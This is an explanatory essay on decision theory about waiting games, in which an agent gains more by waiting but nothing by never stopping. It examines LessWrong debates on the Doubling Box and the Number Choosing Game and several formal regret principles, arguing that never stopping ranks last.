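# Should a rational agent ever stop when waiting always pays more? Regret, time and the policy of never stopping

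## The waiting game and the terms needed to discuss it

A waiting game is a choice problem in which an agent collects a payment only by stopping, and each further step of waiting makes the payment larger. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and values, ordinarily recommends whichever option is worth most. That advice fails in a waiting game because stopping one step later always pays more than stopping now, but an agent that always waits another step collects nothing, which is less than it could have had by stopping at the start.

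Philosophers, mathematicians and economists have studied related problems. One of the plainest statements of this one is *The Doubling Box*, posted in 2012 by a member writing as Mestroyer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making.

### The Doubling Box

Mestroyer's box starts with one token worth 1 utilon, the forum's word for a unit of value to the agent. Each day the contents double. Opening the box gives the owner the tokens and permanently ends the doubling. The owner is immortal, has no other way of getting utilons, and loses nothing by remembering the box or trading in the tokens. An owner who opens the box after ten doublings gets 1,024 tokens and would have gotten 2,048 by waiting another day, but an owner who never opens it gets none.

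Mestroyer's answer depends on the owner's limits. If a mind with finitely many states returns to an earlier state while waiting, it will keep repeating itself, so it will wait forever and get nothing. It should wait as long as it can without entering such a loop, then open the box. No solution is best for everyone, but each finite mind has a best one. A commenter objected that a finite machine with an unlimited notebook need not loop, since it may read something different in the notebook each time it returns to the same state. The commenter granted that a finite world has no room for such a notebook, but added that it has no room for the box either. That seems right. Mestroyer gets a best day for opening the box by assuming a limit on the owner that isn't part of the game.

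### Three versions of the game

Some of the arguments about waiting games depend on how fast the payment grows, so it helps to fix three versions.

In the *linear* version, stopping at step n pays n. The LessWrong user casebash named this version the "Waiting Game" in the comments on *The Number Choosing Game*, a thread from January 2016. In the *bounded* version, stopping at step n pays 100n/(n+1), which approaches 100 but never reaches it. In the *doubling* version, stopping at step n pays 2ⁿ, which is Mestroyer's box with the first doubling counted as step 1. Never stopping pays 0 in all three versions.

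| | Linear | Bounded | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at step n | n | 100n/(n+1) | 2ⁿ |
| Stop at step 1 | 1 | 50 | 2 |
| Stop at step 10 | 10 | about 90.9 | 1,024 |
| Stop at step 100 | 100 | about 99.0 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ |
| Never stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting one more step always increases the amount the agent can collect. In the linear version it adds 1, however long the agent has waited. In the doubling version it adds as much as the agent could already collect. In the bounded version the additions shrink fast but never reach zero. Going from step 1 to step 2 adds about 16.7, from step 10 to step 11 about 0.76, and from step 100 to step 101 less than 0.01.

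### Why no step is the best one

A *policy* is a rule for whether to stop or continue at every step. Mathematicians usually call this a strategy when they work on Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that chooses an action at each stage and collects rewards along the way. In *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (2026), for instance, a strategy assigns a probability to each available action based on the history so far.

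If we ignore chance, a policy for a waiting game either stops at some step n or continues at every step, which is the *never-stop policy*. No policy is best, because stopping at step n+1 always beats stopping at step n, and stopping at step 1 beats never stopping. A commenter on *The Doubling Box* reduced the problem in the same way and noted that a rule that ignores the date can only prescribe "open" every day or "wait" every day. Both do badly, so a useful policy has to keep track of the step number.

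"The most the agent can get" can mean either the maximum or the supremum of the payoffs. The *maximum* of a set of payoffs is a payoff in the set that no other payoff exceeds. The *supremum* is the smallest number that no payoff in the set exceeds, and it need not belong to the set. The bounded version has a supremum of 100 but no maximum. The linear and doubling versions have neither a maximum nor a finite supremum. In the bounded version, the shortfall from 100 after n steps is 100/(n+1), so an agent that stops at step 9,999 is only 0.01 short of a sum it could never have collected. In the linear version, the payoffs have no upper bound, so an agent at step 9,999 is no closer to one than it was at step 1.

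Infinite problems often have no maximum. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) notes that a decision process with infinitely many states may have no optimal strategy, even when the agent only aims to reach a target. With finitely many states and transitions, an optimal strategy always exists for the objectives the paper studies. A waiting game has infinitely many states because the payment depends on the step number, which has no upper limit.

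Letting the agent toss coins does not help in the bounded version, because any random mixture of stopping steps pays less than 100 on average, and some fixed step pays more than that average. Several of Mestroyer's commenters worked out that the doubling version is different. If the agent stops at each step with probability p, and p is one half or less, the expected payment (each possible payment multiplied by its probability, then added up) is infinite, although every stop pays a finite sum. An agent that tosses a fair coin each day therefore has an infinite expected payment and a 50 per cent chance of receiving the smallest prize. Anyone who calls this a solution must accept that a fair coin is exactly as good as one that comes up "stop" once in a million tosses, which the commenter who assembled the calculation found paradoxical.

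The policies "stop at step 10", "stop at step 1,000" and "stop at step 1,000,000" agree with the never-stop policy for longer and longer, and in the bounded version their payments approach 100. But the never-stop policy itself pays 0. Bartha, Barker and Hájek, in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this pattern "discontinuity at infinity", in which a sequence of reasonable-looking choices converges on a limit choice worth far less than the value the sequence was approaching.

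### Unlimited payoffs are not the cause

Putting a ceiling on utility does not remove the problem, although readers new to it often blame the size of the prizes. At least four LessWrong writers have shown this with their own numbers. Mestroyer describes a second box whose contents are worth 5 on the first day, then 7.5, then 8.75, and so on towards 10. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment under his post *Trust in Bayes*, offers to trade $0.50 for $0.75 the next day and $0.75 for $0.875 the day after, with $1 as the ceiling. He attributes the problem to the fact that the upper bound of the plans is not itself one of the plans. Stuart Armstrong, in *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, lets the agent name any number r above zero and collect 1 − r, so r/2 would always have been a better answer. casebash lets the player name any number below 100.

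Armstrong attributes the problem to the options, because there are infinitely many of them and none has the largest payoff. Both conditions matter. If the agent had a deadline of 100 steps, stopping at step 100 would be best in all three versions. Stopping at step 1 would be best if the steps were endless but the payment shrank with waiting.

One of Armstrong's commenters pointed out that an agent that recognises only finitely many levels of utility does not have the problem. This is true of the bounded version, where if the agent treats 99.99 as being as good as anything above it, step 9,999 is as good as any later step. But the same commenter proposed another game, in which the agent names a whole number n, then goes to Hell with probability 1/n and to Heaven otherwise. This game has no best n even for an agent with only two levels of utility. The agent avoids the problem here only if it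 stops caring about very small differences in probability, which standard expected utility theory does not permit.

### Utility measures value and cannot be spent

The figures in the table stand for *utility*, a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. Misreading this term causes a lot of confusion about waiting games. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, most decision theorists today take utility to measure preference, so that A has more utility than B for an agent if the agent prefers A to B. The philosopher John Broome takes it to measure how good outcomes objectively are. On either reading, "Utility is not a resource", as Richard Kennaway wrote in the comments to *The Number Choosing Game*, so nobody can acquire it, save it up and spend it later.

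People who miss this propose solutions that don't work. One reader of the Doubling Box proposed waiting until the box held enough utilons to buy two more boxes. Another reasoned that an immortal owner must spread the payment over infinitely many future days, which leaves next to nothing per day, so no day is the wrong one to open the box. The reply was that the number of utilons already measures how much the agent values the world in which it makes that choice, so dividing it again is a mistake. Another commenter calculated that after a year of doubling, the box would have to give an owner who values paperclips about 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁹ of them, though the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But utility need not be proportional to the amount of anything. If each extra paperclip doubles the utility of the owner's whole collection, the box only has to add one paperclip a day.

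Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the temperature unchanged. The 0 for never stopping therefore has no absolute meaning and serves to place that outcome below all the others. When no chance is involved, only the order of the utilities matters. By order alone, the linear, bounded and doubling versions are the same game, because each ranks later stops above earlier ones and puts never stopping last. They differ only when the problem also includes something like a gamble, a cost of delay, or an interest in the size of a shortfall.

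### Two ways in which time can matter

*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) defines intertemporal choices as decisions that trade off costs and benefits occurring at different times. Whether a waiting game is an intertemporal choice depends on what the agent's utility covers.

*Undated utility* depends only on the size of the payment. A payment of 10 is worth the same tomorrow as in a million years. An agent with undated utility has *indifference to duration*, meaning it does not care how long a payment takes to arrive. In *The Number Choosing Game*, casebash built this into the rules by compensating the player for any utility lost through time spent speaking.

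*Time-indexed utility* depends on when a payment arrives or on how long the agent holds it. People arguing about waiting games tend to confuse the two. In the first case, the payment has its whole effect on arrival, and the agent gives it less weight the later it arrives, which economists call *discounting*. In the second, the agent benefits from the payment every day it holds it, as a homeowner gets shelter every night. This agent can regard all days as equally important and still lose by waiting, because it will have had fewer days of benefit by any given date.

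Suppose the linear version runs at one step per day, and a payment of n yields a benefit of n on every day from the day of stopping onwards. An agent that stops on day 1 has a total benefit of 1 by the end of that day, while an agent that waits for day 2 has nothing. By the end of day 2 both totals are 2. By the end of day 3 the early stopper has 3 and the late stopper has 4, and the gap keeps widening. The early stopper's lead is always temporary, but it lasts longer when both agents stop later. An agent that stops on day 101 trails one that stopped on day 100 until day 200, and leads after that. An agent that never stops permanently trails every other agent from the day that agent stops.

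It matters whether the rising numbers in a waiting game are payments or utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) explains that most contemporary decision theorists let an outcome include every fact about the situation that matters to the agent. If delay matters, it is part of the outcome, and the utility number already reflects it. One of Mestroyer's commenters gave the example of a box that offers a cure for cancer on day 1, a cure for cancer on day 2, and so on. These are different outcomes, since people die of cancer in the meantime. To keep utility level from one day to the next, the box would have to add an extra benefit that made up for a day's deaths. Someone who accepts that utility rises with every step, and then objects that waiting has a downside for the agent, has either counted that downside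 twice or switched to a different game.

In 2016, a reader commenting on casebash's thread argued that the only reason to stop is regret at not having had the payment sooner, so an agent indifferent to duration should never stop. Does regret give an agent a reason to stop, whether "regret" means a painful feeling or the shortfall between what the agent got and what another available choice would have given? What changes when waiting reduces the payment's value, through discounting or lost days of benefit? If every other available policy pays more than never stopping, can never stopping still be rational for a pure maximiser, an agent that cares only about the size of its payment?

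## The regret argument for stopping and the reply that one should never stop

The regret argument comes from the comments under *The Number Choosing Game*, in which casebash argued that perfect rationality is impossible in some imaginable worlds. In one comment thread, readers disputed what the game's rules implied, and one concluded that a rational player would never stop.

### The game and its rules

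A player names any finite number x and gains x utility, and the game ends. A player who names x + 1 does better than one who names x and loses nothing by doing so, so casebash calls that player more rational. Because there is no largest number, a more rational player is always possible, and no player is perfectly rational. This conclusion depends on defining perfect rationality as the ability to maximise utility, a definition casebash warns is contentious.

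casebash tries to exclude every practical limit. The players are celestial beings who can name a number of any length without time or effort. For readers who think that even a celestial being needs time to speak, casebash has a device pay out the compensation for speaking time while the player speaks. In a follow-up post, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, casebash places the game outside regular time, so that playing it uses up no other opportunity. casebash grants that a best choice exists in our own universe, where a mortal player must weigh a longer number against the time it takes and the danger of dying before finishing it.

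The speaking device turns naming a number into a waiting game. A player who keeps saying "nine" makes the number larger with each digit, but collects only after stopping and gets nothing by talking forever. casebash thought of the waiting version first, while reading a post by Yudkowsky about rational agents who might get stuck in an endless loop when forming a coalition.

Two other games in the post are useful for judging the policy of never stopping. In the Exploding Exponential Coin Game, the player starts with 100 utility and may flip a coin any number of times. Heads triples the player's utility and tails destroys it all. Each flip multiplies the expected utility by 1.5, so a plan of ten flips is worth about 5,767 in expectation. But that plan leaves the player with nothing in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, and a player who commits to flipping forever cannot gain anything.

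In the Unlimited Swap game, one player holds an item worth 1 and another holds an item worth 2. The holder of the lesser item can end the game or swap items, which passes the same choice to the other player. casebash points out that waiting forever is the best plan against an opponent whose patience will run out. If both players have infinite patience, they swap forever and both miss out. Never stopping can work in this game because the other player may end it, but in a waiting game nobody else can.

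### How a commenter got from regret to never stopping

OrphanWilde, another LessWrong user, said that most people would not wait forever for an apple, because they would die or get bored, or because they have better things to do. OrphanWilde then imagined that they live forever, never get bored, and sit in a closed time loop that returns them to their lives having lost nothing. OrphanWilde argued that once casebash has removed every reason not to wait forever, nobody should be surprised that waiting forever is correct. casebash objected that a player has to leave the loop at some point to get the apple.

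A commenter whom LessWrong now lists only as "anonymous" then considered an agent who could stop at time t1 but waits until a later time t2. The commenter claimed that the only reason to stop at t1 is that the agent will otherwise regret having gone without the available utility from t1 until t2. casebash answered that the rules prevent any such loss, since the player receives the utility on stopping and is compensated for any loss from speaking, but that a player who never stops never gains any utility.

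The commenter accepted all of this and concluded that the "rational" thing is never to stop speaking. The commenter admitted that such a player never gains any utility, but said that a player who stops early misses out on future utility. In the commenter's view, calling a player who stopped after a million years "more rational" than one still speaking after a billion adds a value judgement that is not in the scenario.

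When Slider, another participant, objected, the commenter laid down three stipulations:

1. The agent cares only about getting the highest number possible.
2. The agent is utterly indifferent to how long this takes.
3. The agent can generate value only by speaking the number. If it could have generated value in other ways, it gets explicit compensation for them once it finishes speaking.

The commenter then compared Bob, who stopped at Graham's number (finite, but far too large to write out in ordinary digits), with Jim, who is still speaking. If Jim's goal is to beat Bob, he only has to stop at Graham's number plus one. Jim hasn't failed at anything so far, and because time never ends in this game, nobody will ever add up the results and find him with nothing. The commenter wrote that "we never mark the ongoer's homework," so it is nonsense to say that Jim has a utility of 0 at the end.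 The commenter conceded that a player who never stops cannot win, but held that they cannot lose either.

### What the other commenters replied

Slider's main reply was that continuing is better only if the player eventually stops. A player who never stops gets 0, which is less than any two-digit number. Never stopping does not lead to infinite utility, because that is not a possible result.

Slider illustrated this with a trader who cares only about wine. The trader can buy wheat for $5, sell it for $10, and buy wine for $7. Two rounds of wheat trading earn more than enough for the first purchase of wine. But buying wine means giving up the licence to trade wheat, which would eventually let the trader afford any amount of wine, so at every moment it looks foolish to give it up for a finite amount. A trader who always reasons this way never drinks any wine, so Slider concluded that a strategy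 must include a move that exchanges the gains for what the agent wants.

OrphanWilde defended waiting forever by asking casebash what infinite time multiplied by zero cost comes to. casebash replied that zero times infinity is undefined. OrphanWilde has the stronger point here, since even an endless series of days with no cost adds up to no cost. But the player who never stops gets no apple, which is worse than getting an apple at no cost. By removing the costs of delay, casebash removed the reasons to stop early, but the player still has a reason to stop eventually, because stopping is the only way to get an apple.

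Three other commenters criticised casebash's notion of perfect rationality. dxu argued that a utility maximiser cannot exist where there is no maximum utility, just as an unstoppable force and an immovable object cannot exist in the same universe. On dxu's view, casebash had assumed the contradiction by equating rationality with maximising.

Vaniver drew on linear programming, the mathematics of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear formula under linear constraints. A solver can report that no solution satisfies the constraints, that it has found a best value, or that the problem is unbounded. Vaniver thought the right response to casebash's game was to mark it unsolvable, state the reason, and move on. Silver_Swift replied that the player would still have to pick a number. That reply is even stronger in a waiting game, because an agent that marks the problem unsolvable and does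 nothing is still waiting. If it never acts, it gets 0.

gjm saw no reason to define "rational" as "always taking the optimal action". Where no action is optimal, we can still call one course of action more rational than another. casebash agreed with this last point, and told another commenter, kithpendragon, that not stopping is irrational because it gains 0 utility. So although casebash and gjm disagreed about what "perfectly rational" should mean, a ranking by payoff gives them the same verdict on never stopping: it comes last.

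### The argument step by step

The commenter never wrote the argument out in full, but it can be put like this:

1. The agent cares only about the size of the payment and is indifferent to duration.
2. The only reason to stop at one step rather than a later one would be the loss of having the payment in between.
3. An agent that is indifferent to duration does not count that as a loss.
4. So at every step the agent has no reason to stop there rather than later, and it has a reason to wait, because a later stop pays more.
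5. An agent that has a reason to wait at every step should never stop.
6. Therefore the agent should never stop.

The commenter's defence against the charge of ending up with nothing adds one more premise:

7. Never stopping is not a failure, because there is no final date at which the agent's total is 0.

Step 1 is a stipulation, so there is no point in disputing it. Step 2 is true when the agent compares one stopping step with another. If stopping at step 20 pays 20 and stopping at step 10 pays 10, only something about the ten steps between them could favour stopping earlier. Step 3 follows from the meaning of indifference to duration. Step 4 is also true, provided "later" means at some particular later step, but there is a problem with step 5.

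### Why "a later stop is better" does not make never stopping best

An agent at step 10 of the linear version can stop and get 10, stop at step 20 and get 20, or never stop and get 0. Steps 2 to 4 of the argument cover only the first two options and give the agent a reason to prefer stopping at step 20 to stopping at step 10. In step 5, this becomes a reason to prefer never stopping to stopping at step 10, but never stopping yields 10 less.

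The commenter moves from "for every stopping step there is a better one" to "there is a policy better than every stopping step". The same reasoning would take us from "every whole number has a larger one" to "some number is larger than every whole number". The inference may look tempting here because the waiting game does contain a policy that continues past every step, but that policy pays less than any of the policies it is supposed to beat.

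The inference would have worked with a deadline, because an agent that waited whenever waiting was better would collect at the last step, which is the best one. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, explain why such reasoning succeeds in finite problems. Suppose you are choosing a party outfit from finitely many, and your green pants go better than any other pants with whatever else you might wear. Then you must choose an outfit with the green pants, because at least one outfit is best, and any outfit without them could be improved by switching to them. If there were infinitely many outfits, the proof could fail because there might be no best one.

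The commenter's reasoning fails in the same way. In the waiting game, stopping at any step is worse than stopping at the next, which leaves only the policy of never stopping. That policy would be the best if we knew there had to be a best one, but there doesn't have to be, and never stopping remains only because the test compares each step with the next. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares the result of repeatedly reasoning this way to having intransitive preferences, as when someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Each change is an improvement, but together they leave the agent worse off than when it started.

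In the linear version, Slider's condition that the player must stop at some time gets more demanding as the game goes on. Suppose an agent at step n thinks that if it continues, it will stop at the next step with probability 1 − q and never stop with probability q. Continuing is worth (1 − q)(n + 1) on average and stopping is worth n, so continuing is better only if q is below 1/(n + 1). The agent should therefore stop if the chance of never stopping is more than 10 per cent at step 9, or more than 1 per cent at step 99. In the bounded version the limit on q is 1/(n + 1)², which is 1 per cent at step 9. In the doubling version it stays at one half. An agent that follows the never-stop policy has a q of 1, so it never has a good reason to continue in any of the three versions.

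casebash's coin game tests step 5 without relying on an endless wait. One more flip always raises the expected utility by half, so the player always has a reason to flip again. Yet a player who flips forever is certain, with probability 1, to get tails at some point, and from then on has nothing. The commenter did concede that if the universe might collapse at any moment, the player would need a more complex strategy. But any rule that tells the player not to flip forever has to look at where the whole policy leads, beyond the gain from the next flip. Applied to the waiting game, the same rule would condemn never stopping.

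### Whether never stopping can be scored

Premise 7 is meant to block the objection that an agent that never stops gets nothing. We can test it by looking at the agent's whole history or at how the agent is doing at each date.

A whole history covers everything that happens at every date. If the agent never stops, its history contains no payment, and we do not need a last day to know this. The commenter describes the strategy as a short computer program that keeps raising a number for as long as the new value exceeds the old one. Anyone who reads the program can see that it never halts, and can see in the same way that the agent never collects. The commenter also makes claims about the whole history, such as that time never ends and that the agent never loses. If those claims make sense, so does the claim that the agent never gets paid.

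A defender might answer that an endless history has no score, rather than a score of 0. But then we could not say whether never stopping is better or worse than stopping at step 10, so the commenter's conclusion that the agent should never stop would have no support.

jimrandomh suggested a change to the rules that would treat endless improvement more kindly. An agent could hand in an endless list of successively better decisions, and the list would count as optimal if, for any possible decision, it contained one at least as good. In the linear version, the payments that the never-stopping agent turns down (1, 2, 3 and so on) form such a list. But this only helps if someone agrees to accept a list as an answer. Under casebash's rules the agent has to stop to be paid.

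Checking the agent at each step gives a similar result. At step 30 of the linear version, an agent that stopped at step 10 has 10, one that stopped at step 20 has 20, and one that never stops has 0. The never-stopping agent is level with agents that have not stopped yet and behind all those that have. This remains true at every later step, and the number of agents ahead of it keeps growing.

The commenter replied that if somebody assessed the players at a particular time, the player still speaking could stop then and get more than anyone who had stopped earlier. That is true, but that player is following the policy "stop when assessed". If the assessment comes at step 30, this policy pays 30, just like "stop at step 30". If no assessment ever comes, it pays 0. Either way, the player earns nothing by never stopping. The commenter makes the same mistake in claiming that anyone who stops will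 lose a contest of utility because the others can always stop later for more. The others get more only if they do stop, as Jim must to beat Bob.

Elsewhere in the comments to *The Number Choosing Game*, Slider defined a "sucker" option as one that is worth less than another possible choice. Every number in the game is a sucker option because a larger one was available, so Slider remarked that "winning" is different from "not losing". The commenter claims that the player who never stops at least does not lose. By Slider's definition, however, never stopping is also a sucker option, because it is worth less than naming any positive number. Even a player who names 10 does better, and does worse only than players who name larger numbers.

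### When the agent enjoys the payment every day

The commenter's remark about regret makes more sense in the daily version of the linear game, where an agent that stops on day n receives a benefit of n every day. The benefit here begins on the day after stopping, which keeps the figures round and shifts the results by at most a day. The table gives the total benefit by the end of each day.

| End of day | Stop on day 10 | Stop on day 20 | Never stop |
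|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 150 | 100 | 0 |
| 30 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 40 | 300 | 400 | 0 |
| 100 | 900 | 1,600 | 0 |

By day 20 the early stopper is 100 ahead. From then on it gets 10 a day while the later stopper gets 20, so its lead shrinks by 10 a day and is gone on day 30, after which the later stopper stays ahead. In general, an agent that stops on day m has a total of m(T − m) by the end of day T. Setting m(T − m) equal to n(T − n) gives T = m + n, so agents who stop on days m and n are level on day m + n.

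Suppose the agent lives for T days. Stopping on day n gives it a total benefit of n(T − n). If it waits one more day, it loses that day's benefit of n but gains 1 on each of the T − n − 1 days left after that. Waiting is worth it as long as those remaining days outnumber the days already spent waiting, so the best time to stop is halfway through life, on day T/2, for a total of T²/4. An agent with 100 days to live should stop on day 50, for a total of 2,500. Stopping on day 10 or day 90 would give it only 900, and waiting until day 100 would give it nothing.

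The regret argument has force for this agent. If it waits from day 10 to day 20 and dies on day 25, it will have enjoyed 100 instead of 150. If it dies on day 40, it gains 100 by waiting. In general, waiting from day m to day n leaves the agent worse off only if it dies before day m + n. Regret over the delay therefore gives the agent a reason to stop only when it benefits from having the payment in the meantime and has too little time left to make up what it missed. An agent that cares more about early days than late ones would also have a reason to stop sooner, even if it lived forever.

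An immortal agent that cares equally about every day has no such reason, because an agent that stops later eventually overtakes one that stops early. This agent therefore has no best day to stop, but the commenter's reasoning shows no more than that. The agent still does badly if it never stops. By day 1,000 it is 9,900 behind an agent that stopped on day 10, and the gap grows by 10 every day.

This example also separates two kinds of regret. An agent that is indifferent to duration cannot regret being paid late, so the commenter is right that this kind of regret gives it no reason to stop. It can still regret the size of its payment, and the commenter appeals to this kind of regret in saying that a player who stops early misses out on future utility. By that standard, an agent that stops at step 100 of the linear version gets 1 less than it would have by stopping at step 101, while an agent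 that never stops gets 100 less than it would have by stopping at step 100. Formal rules of regret compare all the available policies in this way. If "regret" means a painful feeling, the pain is another drawback of waiting, and the stipulations already require casebash to make up for it.

It matters when casebash compensates the player for such costs. The device in *The Number Choosing Game* compensates the player for the effort of speaking while the player speaks. But in the third stipulation, the commenter has the player compensated for its other opportunities once it finishes speaking. A player who never finishes would lose those opportunities and never be compensated.

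The commenter had also suggested a more generous arrangement, in which something compensates the agent for the benefit it forgoes by not stopping. The commenter pointed out that the agent then gets the utility it turns down anyway. Suppose that each day a waiting agent receives the benefit it would have had if it had stopped the day before. Over 100 days it collects 1 + 2 + … + 99, or 4,950. An agent that receives the same compensation until it stops on day 50 has only 3,725 by day 100. Never stopping is now an excellent policy, because the agent's daily compensation keeps rising while it waits. But this is no longer a waiting game, in which the agent gets nothing until it stops. Slider suspected that the commenter was mixing up two games, one that rewards the player as it speaks and one that rewards it only afterwards. The commenter's advice is right only for the first.

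## Regret as a principle of choice

The 2016 commenter used "regret" loosely. Decision theorists have turned it into several exact rules, but none specifies a step at which a patient agent should stop. Rules based on how much regret each policy causes rank never stopping last when the amounts are finite, while a rule based only on whether a policy causes any regret doesn't distinguish never stopping from stopping at step 1,000,000.

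### Keeping the largest regret small

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the best-known rule, *minimax regret*, in 1951. For each way the world might turn out, the agent works out how far every option falls short of the best one. It then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

In a waiting game the agent already knows what every stop pays, so the world can turn out in only one way. No stop is best, so regret is the shortfall from the supremum of the payoffs. In the bounded version, stopping at step n has a regret of 100/(n+1), and never stopping has a regret of 100, the largest of all. Savage's rule therefore doesn't favour never stopping, but it selects no stop either, because the next one always has a smaller regret. An agent could decide to tolerate a regret of 1 and stop at any step from 99 onwards, but Savage's rule doesn't determine how much regret to tolerate.

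In the linear and doubling versions the supremum is infinite, so every policy has infinite regret and the rule doesn't rank the policies. We can get a ranking by measuring each policy's shortfall from a fixed step instead, and the agent that never stops then has the largest shortfall. But this is no longer Savage's rule, and it adds nothing to a direct comparison of the payments.

Savage's rule, minimax regret, can recommend when to stop if the agent doesn't know when the game will close. Suppose the linear game will close after some step between 1 and 100, the agent has no idea which, and anyone still waiting then gets nothing. An agent that plans to stop at step 10 risks a regret of 90, because the game might stay open until step 100. One that plans to stop at step 90 risks a regret of 89, because the game might close after step 89. One that plans never to stop risks a regret of 100. Planning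 to stop at step 50 or 51 keeps the largest possible regret to 50, the lowest of any plan. The rule can recommend a step only because the game has a last possible closing date. If that date moves to step 1,000, the recommended stop moves to step 500 or 501, and if there is no last date, every plan again has unlimited regret.

### When regret is painful

In 1982 David Bell, and independently Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, published theories in which people expect to feel regret and take it into account when they choose. They wanted to explain why people choose between gambles in ways that expected utility theory fails to predict. In a simple form of Loomes and Sugden's theory, an agent that gets x when it could have had y has a satisfaction of x + R(x − y). R is zero if the two payments are equal, positive if the agent got the larger one, and negative if it got the smaller.

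When both payments are certain, this does not change the choice, because the larger payment was already better and the agent now also enjoys having picked it. Stopping at step 11 is still better than stopping at step 10, and either is still better than never stopping.

Now suppose that regret hurts only agents that stop, and lowers their payoff by k times what one more step would have added. In the linear version, stopping at step n is then worth n − k, so later stops are still better and any stop after step k beats getting nothing. In the bounded version the penalty shrinks as the agent waits, so later stops are better there too. But in the doubling version one more step would have added 2ⁿ, so stopping is worth (1 − k)2ⁿ. If k is 1.5, stopping is worth −1 at step 1 and −512 at step 10. An agent that never stops gets 0, which is better than stopping at any step.

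Here regret is a reason never to stop, the opposite of what the commenter had in mind. The result is fragile because it requires an agent that regrets missing the next doubling when it stops but doesn't regret the sums it passes up by waiting. This kind of regret also changes the game, since waiting no longer makes stopping more attractive.

An agent can also feel regret while waiting, like someone who keeps wishing they already had the money. If each step of waiting reduces the total by 1 in the bounded version, the best policy is to stop at step 9, where the agent receives 90 and loses 9 to regret, for a total of 81. Stopping one step earlier or later gives about 80.9. If each step reduces the total by half a unit in the linear version, stopping at step n is worth n/2, so there is still no best time to stop. If the numbers in the game are utilities, they already include these feelings.

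### Certain frustration

Other rules concern regret that an agent can foresee. Alan Hájek stated one of them in 2005 as part of the Cable Guy paradox. Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff examine the paradox at length in *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox* (2008).

The cable guy will come to your house at some time between 8 am and 4 pm, and you have no idea when. You can bet at even odds that he will come by noon or that he will come after noon. Some time is certain to pass after 8 am before he arrives, and the chance that he will come by noon will then fall below a half. If he hasn't come by 10 am, it is a third. If you bet on the morning, you are therefore certain to wish at some point that you had bet on the afternoon. Nothing comparable is certain to happen if you bet on the afternoon. According to Hájek's principle of avoiding certain frustration, you should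 not choose an option if you are certain that a rational future self will prefer the other one, unless this is true of both options. By this principle you should bet on the afternoon, although the two bets are equally good according to expected utility theory.

Hájek rejects the principle, and so do Kierland and colleagues. They first point out that a bet can be worth taking even if you will *nearly* certainly regret it at some point. Suppose the cable guy might also come in the ten minutes before 8 am, and the morning bet covers those minutes. That bet now wins about 51 per cent of the time, so you should take it, even though you have a 98 per cent chance of regretting it at some point. It would be odd if raising that chance to 100 per cent were enough to rule the bet out. Sesardić, in *Avoid Certain Frustration*, argues against the principle with another modified case, in which the choice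 it recommends is much less appealing.

Another possible reason to distrust the principle comes from a 2023 discussion on the philosopher Alexander Pruss's blog. A volunteer with an onerous job may be sure to regret signing up while doing the work, but still be glad afterwards. Someone who bets that the cable guy will come in the morning is also sure to feel some regret along the way, but may not regret the bet in the end, because it wins half the time.

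An agent in a waiting game cannot use this excuse. If it stops at step 10 of the linear version, it will always be true that stopping at step 11 would have paid more. But Hájek's exception for cases in which both options lead to regret does help, if we extend it to more than two options. An agent that stops is certain to wish it had stopped later, and an agent that never stops, and knows it, is certain to wish it had stopped at some point. Since every policy leads to regret, the principle rules out none of them.

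### How much regret, and when

Kierland and colleagues think the principle goes wrong by ignoring the size of the regret. They treat regret as a shortfall in utility, not a painful feeling, and gladness as the same quantity with the sign reversed. You can weigh regret if you know its amount, but if you know only that you will have some, it may be so slight that any allowance you make for it is far too large.

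They then show that choosing by expected gladness always gives the same result as choosing by expected utility. So regret, measured as a shortfall, gives the agent no reason to stop beyond those the payments already give.

Their analysis is also relevant to the commenter's defence that nobody ever adds up the results of a player who never stops. Kierland and colleagues first measure regret at the end of the day, meaning any time after the bet has paid out. For an agent that never stops, there is no such time. But they then argue that a particular amount of regret is enough, even without a particular time. An agent that never stops knows in advance how far it will fall short of one that stops at step 10, so it can take that amount into account.

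### Foreseeing a change of mind

In *No Regrets*, Frank Arntzenius (2007) proposes a broader requirement, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He calls it "Piaf's maxim" after the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien". He makes part of it exact with *Desire Reflection*, the principle that how much you want something now should equal the average of how much you might want it later, weighted by probability. In symbols, Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X)), where Des₁ and Des₂ are the strengths of your desire at the earlier and later times and E₁ is your expectation at the earlier time.

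This allows your tastes to change. You may like bananas today and know that you will like oranges tomorrow. But it rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that same lunch. Someone who does this seems open to exploitation. Arntzenius imagines a customer who pays 10 cents today to switch an order from orange juice to coffee, then pays another 10 cents tomorrow to switch it back. The customer could expect this and refuse the first switch, but Arntzenius still finds such a foreseeable reversal worrying.

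He relies mainly on a weaker version, under which new evidence alone should not produce a foreseeable reversal. He supports it by imagining a friend who shares your beliefs and values and then learns something you don't know. The friend isn't allowed to share the information but can tell you what to do, and surely you should follow that advice. Your better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend.

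An agent violates Desire Reflection when its later wishes conflict with its earlier ones. An agent that stops at step 10 of a waiting game doesn't violate it, because the agent prefers the payment at step 20 to the payment at step 10 by the same proportion before and after it stops, and it learns nothing new in between. It can foresee wishing it had waited, but it already has that wish when it stops. An agent that never stops need not change its mind either, because it can rank never stopping last throughout. The agent in a waiting game has consistent wishes, but no available policy satisfies them.

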